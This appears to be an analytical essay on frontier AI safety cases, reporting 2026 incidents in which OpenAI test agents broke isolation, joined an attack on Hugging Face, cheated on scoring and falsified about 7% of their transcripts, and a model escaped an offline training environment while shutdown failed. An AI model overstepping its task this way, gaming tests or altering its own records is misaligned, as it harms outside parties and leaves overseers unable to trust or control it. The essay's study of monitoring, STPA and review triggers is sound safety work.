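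In July 2026, OpenAI tested how well its models could attack software by running tens of thousands of agents, which are copies of a model that carry out long tasks on their own. Some of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI invited three outside investigators, two from METR and one from the nonprofit Redwood Research, who spent six days at its offices. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration in the OpenAI incident* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), the agents "were meant to be fully isolated from one another". About 1,200 of them communicated anyway, and about 700 joined the attack.

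The investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. Many had received tasks that were unintentionally impossible and had started looking for ways to cheat. Some recognized that attacking another company was outside their task but joined in anyway.

The agents also falsified parts of their own records. Wijk and colleagues found small-scale falsification in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. This is a serious problem for safety cases, because developers use such transcripts as evidence of how a model behaves. A developer that had assumed its test environment was isolated would have checked that assumption by reading records that the agents could alter.

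The investigation had limits. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report, although the investigators say that, except where noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. A small part of the agents' activity was missing from the data. The investigators had so much text to review that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They did not examine OpenAI's plans to prevent a repeat, so their report is not evidence that those plans are adequate.

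OpenAI had been warned before the attack. Its technical report on the incident, in which it describes the test environment as secure, lists two earlier episodes. In May, agents communicated with one another in unexpected ways, and in early July they compromised an internal system and caused an outage. According to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), two employees e-mailed top executives months before the attack because they worried that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during tests. Executives told them the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time.

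OpenAI knew from May that agents could communicate when they were not supposed to. From then on, the company's own evidence contradicted the assumption that agents were isolated, much as Davis-Besse had contradicted the assumption about small leaks. Some aspects of the attack were still unforeseen, and one of the investigators later called it "an absolutely wild incident" in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

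Anthropic made a similar mistake about its tests. It disclosed several incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity exercises. Anthropic believed the exercises were simulated and the models had been told so, but the test computers were connected to the internet by mistake. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt to hide what they had done. eWeek reports that Meta has also disclosed a test in which a model reached a real organization.

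A second assumption of isolation failed at OpenAI on September 20, when a research model in a training environment that was supposed to be offline contacted an outside chatbot. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand. OpenAI suspended training and testing of its most capable models until it had checked its repairs, and decided not to resume training the model involved.

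### Whether the published scenarios covered testing

OpenAI's published scenarios mainly covered what people could do with a model after its release. Its May 2026 Frontier Governance Framework covers models deployed externally "and in some cases internally", where the risk is that a model gets around its overseers. The coverage of internal use appears to follow California's SB 53, which requires large developers to assess the risks of using their models in-house. The older Preparedness Framework required safeguards during development only for models at the Critical level, and as of July OpenAI had not placed any model at that level. That framework listed undermining safeguards as a Research Category, and Research Categories have no thresholds.

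OpenAI had described the general danger of a model that evades control, but it had not treated its own tests as a scenario with a threshold. The severity filter would probably have excluded the Hugging Face attack anyway, because it fell far short of OpenAI's definition of severe harm. But an event too small to count as a catastrophe can still show that the argument against expecting a catastrophe is wrong.

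In July, outside experts were already warning that OpenAI might have crossed its own red lines, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that most of the company's Preparedness Framework dated from 2023, when many of the concerns were still theoretical.

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the models ran with reduced safeguards so that the company could measure the full extent of their cyber abilities. Reducing safeguards is the right way to find out what the strongest attacker could do with a model, but it was also part of what made the tests dangerous. It puts the least restrained version of the model inside the developer's own network before anyone has established how dangerous that version is. A developer that tests for the strongest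 misuse therefore needs a safety case for the test as well as for the release.

A more methodical search might have found these gaps. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, notes that AI companies identify hazards through workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, and describe no systematic method. STPA, or Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis, is one that aviation and car companies use. The analyst maps who or what controls each part of a system, including people and software, and asks four things about every command:

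- Could harm follow if nobody gives the command?
- Could harm follow if somebody gives it?
- Could it come too early, too late or in the wrong order?
- Could it last too long or stop too soon?

Asking the first and third questions about the command "shut down the run" leads directly to the failure of September 20. Mylius had listed a delayed shutdown among the examples a year earlier. In a pilot study at Google, two engineers working part-time for five months used STPA to find defects that, if fixed, would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. STPA is less helpful for predicting what a model will try to do, because it examines the system around the model.

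### What OpenAI changed

On September 28, eight days after the second failure, OpenAI published its guidelines for safety cases in frontier training. The Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn sets out the details in 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*:

1. The training team argues that the run is safe, covering how it trains the model to behave, how it contains the model and how it monitors it.
2. Someone from another team writes a dissent, which looks for holes in the argument and gives an independent estimate of the risk. The training team has to answer it.
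3. Senior leaders review both documents. They include a head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run.
4. If a new finding could invalidate the safety case, such as a newly discovered security flaw, the company immediately carries out a plan to pause every affected run.
5. After a serious incident, researchers look for the root cause, and the company publishes its conclusions.

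The guidelines also call for records that nobody can alter, which addresses the problem of the falsified transcripts. The leader of each run is personally responsible for the safety case, and the company considers this in performance reviews.

The fourth step is the most important for revising scenarios because it ties a discovery to a decision. If OpenAI applied such a rule to tests as well as training, the May episode should have stopped the July tests until someone had shown that agents could no longer communicate. The rule can also discourage people from reporting problems, since reporting a flaw may halt a colleague's work for weeks.

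Another rule pauses training automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. On September 20, a person acknowledged the alert after three minutes, and the run went on for hours. The pause should instead depend on whether somebody has dealt with the problem.

OpenAI's account of how it manages risk, published on November 18, partly closes this gap. Frontier training now takes place without internet access, and a central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. If monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, the work stops automatically, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. If all of this had worked in September, the model would have had about 15 minutes instead of nearly three hours. Almost all of those 15 minutes would have been the delay before the alert, so faster detection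 would now help more than a faster stop.

The written dissent depends on someone being willing to write it. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, one of whom had co-led its work on safety cases. Their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, says that the dismissals have left former colleagues afraid to speak. According to *被OpenAI解雇后，三名安全研究员联名公开信曝光内幕* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 机器之心, OpenAI said the three had broken its rules on sensitive information and were suspected of sharing secrets with an outside safety organization. The three have an obvious interest in their version, and a company may punish leaks. But an employee who is unsure which conversations are allowed will probably write a milder dissent. Assigning the dissent to a named person helps, because that person has then been told to criticize the safety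 case.

### What outsiders find

Outside reviewers have less at stake than the developer. Six people reviewed Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, each working about a day a week for three months, which adds up to roughly four months of one person's time. They found that the case didn't define severe harm and had several gaps in what it covered.

DeepMind's argument applied to "internal deployment", but did not specify who would use the model or for what. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* points out that this could mean a small research team or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees and products such as Android and Chrome. The argument also left open whether the "model" included the tools, long-term memory and filters around it. DeepMind assesses misuse and misalignment separately, so neither category covered a person who misuses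 a scheming model.

One of DeepMind's premises was that people under ordinary workplace oversight can't cause severe harm. DeepMind labeled the evidence for this as threat modeling and examples. When the reviewers looked for this evidence, they found a short paragraph comparing AI models with employees. A stranger who checks each reference will notice weak support that authors may miss after believing a premise for years.

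The reviewers also found that the safety case had no justified expiry date. DeepMind assumed that if a model stayed below an early-warning level, any model it developed before the next round of tests would also be safe. But the case relied on the model lacking situational awareness and stealth. Situational awareness makes an AI product more useful, so DeepMind's engineers were working to increase it. The reviewers wanted DeepMind to specify which observed behavior would invalidate the case.

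The external reviewers could not see DeepMind's unpublished work, so some of what they called missing may exist. Reviews after an incident need even more access. METR wants independent investigators to establish which safeguards were active, whether the agents deceived anyone, and whether the planned repairs address the root cause. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR concedes that this could take weeks or months and suggests publishing the basic facts sooner.

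### When to reopen the choice

A developer can write the triggers for a review into the safety case before anything goes wrong.

| Trigger | Example | What to reopen |
|---|---|---|
| Near miss | Test agents communicate although the safety case assumes they can't | Every claim that depends on isolation |
| New ability | A model completes an attack that it failed in the last round, or gains a new tool | Scenarios left out because the model could not finish a step |
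| Changed baseline | A rival publishes an equally capable model, or defenders fix a common flaw | Estimates of marginal risk |
| New kind of user | A model tested for 50 researchers becomes available to the whole company | The attacker specifications and the monitoring |
| Expired date | Six months pass without new tests | The whole safety case |

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework already contains some of these. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that the company must update its assessment if a model's abilities change materially or a new integration raises the risk, and that it reviews the framework at least every 12 months. A year is too long to wait between reviews of the scenarios, since the best models went from being unable to complete the 32-step simulated attack to being able to within about two months.

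Near misses are the most informative trigger, because they supply evidence without the disaster. After Three Mile Island, the NRC began to estimate, for each serious malfunction at a reactor, the chance that it would have gone on to damage the core. Adding up these chances gives a rough frequency:

F = (q₁ + q₂ + … + qₙ) / T

Each q is the chance that one near miss would have become an accident, and T is the period in years. Suppose an AI developer has had four near misses in two years and judges that they had a 10%, 5%, 3% and 2% chance of causing serious harm outside the company. These add up to 0.2, and dividing by two years gives an F of 0.1, or one serious incident every ten years, although none has happened yet. If the safety case is based on one in 1,000 years, the developer should reopen it. The values of q are judgments, and the method works only if employees report near misses,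 so a lack of reports does not establish that a developer is safe.

An expiry date has an effect only if the developer decides beforehand what happens when it passes. If the model runs on the company's own servers, the developer could limit it to the users and tools covered by the last review until a new review is complete. The developer of an open-weight model can't do this, so before release it has to consider every trigger that might occur for as long as people use the model.
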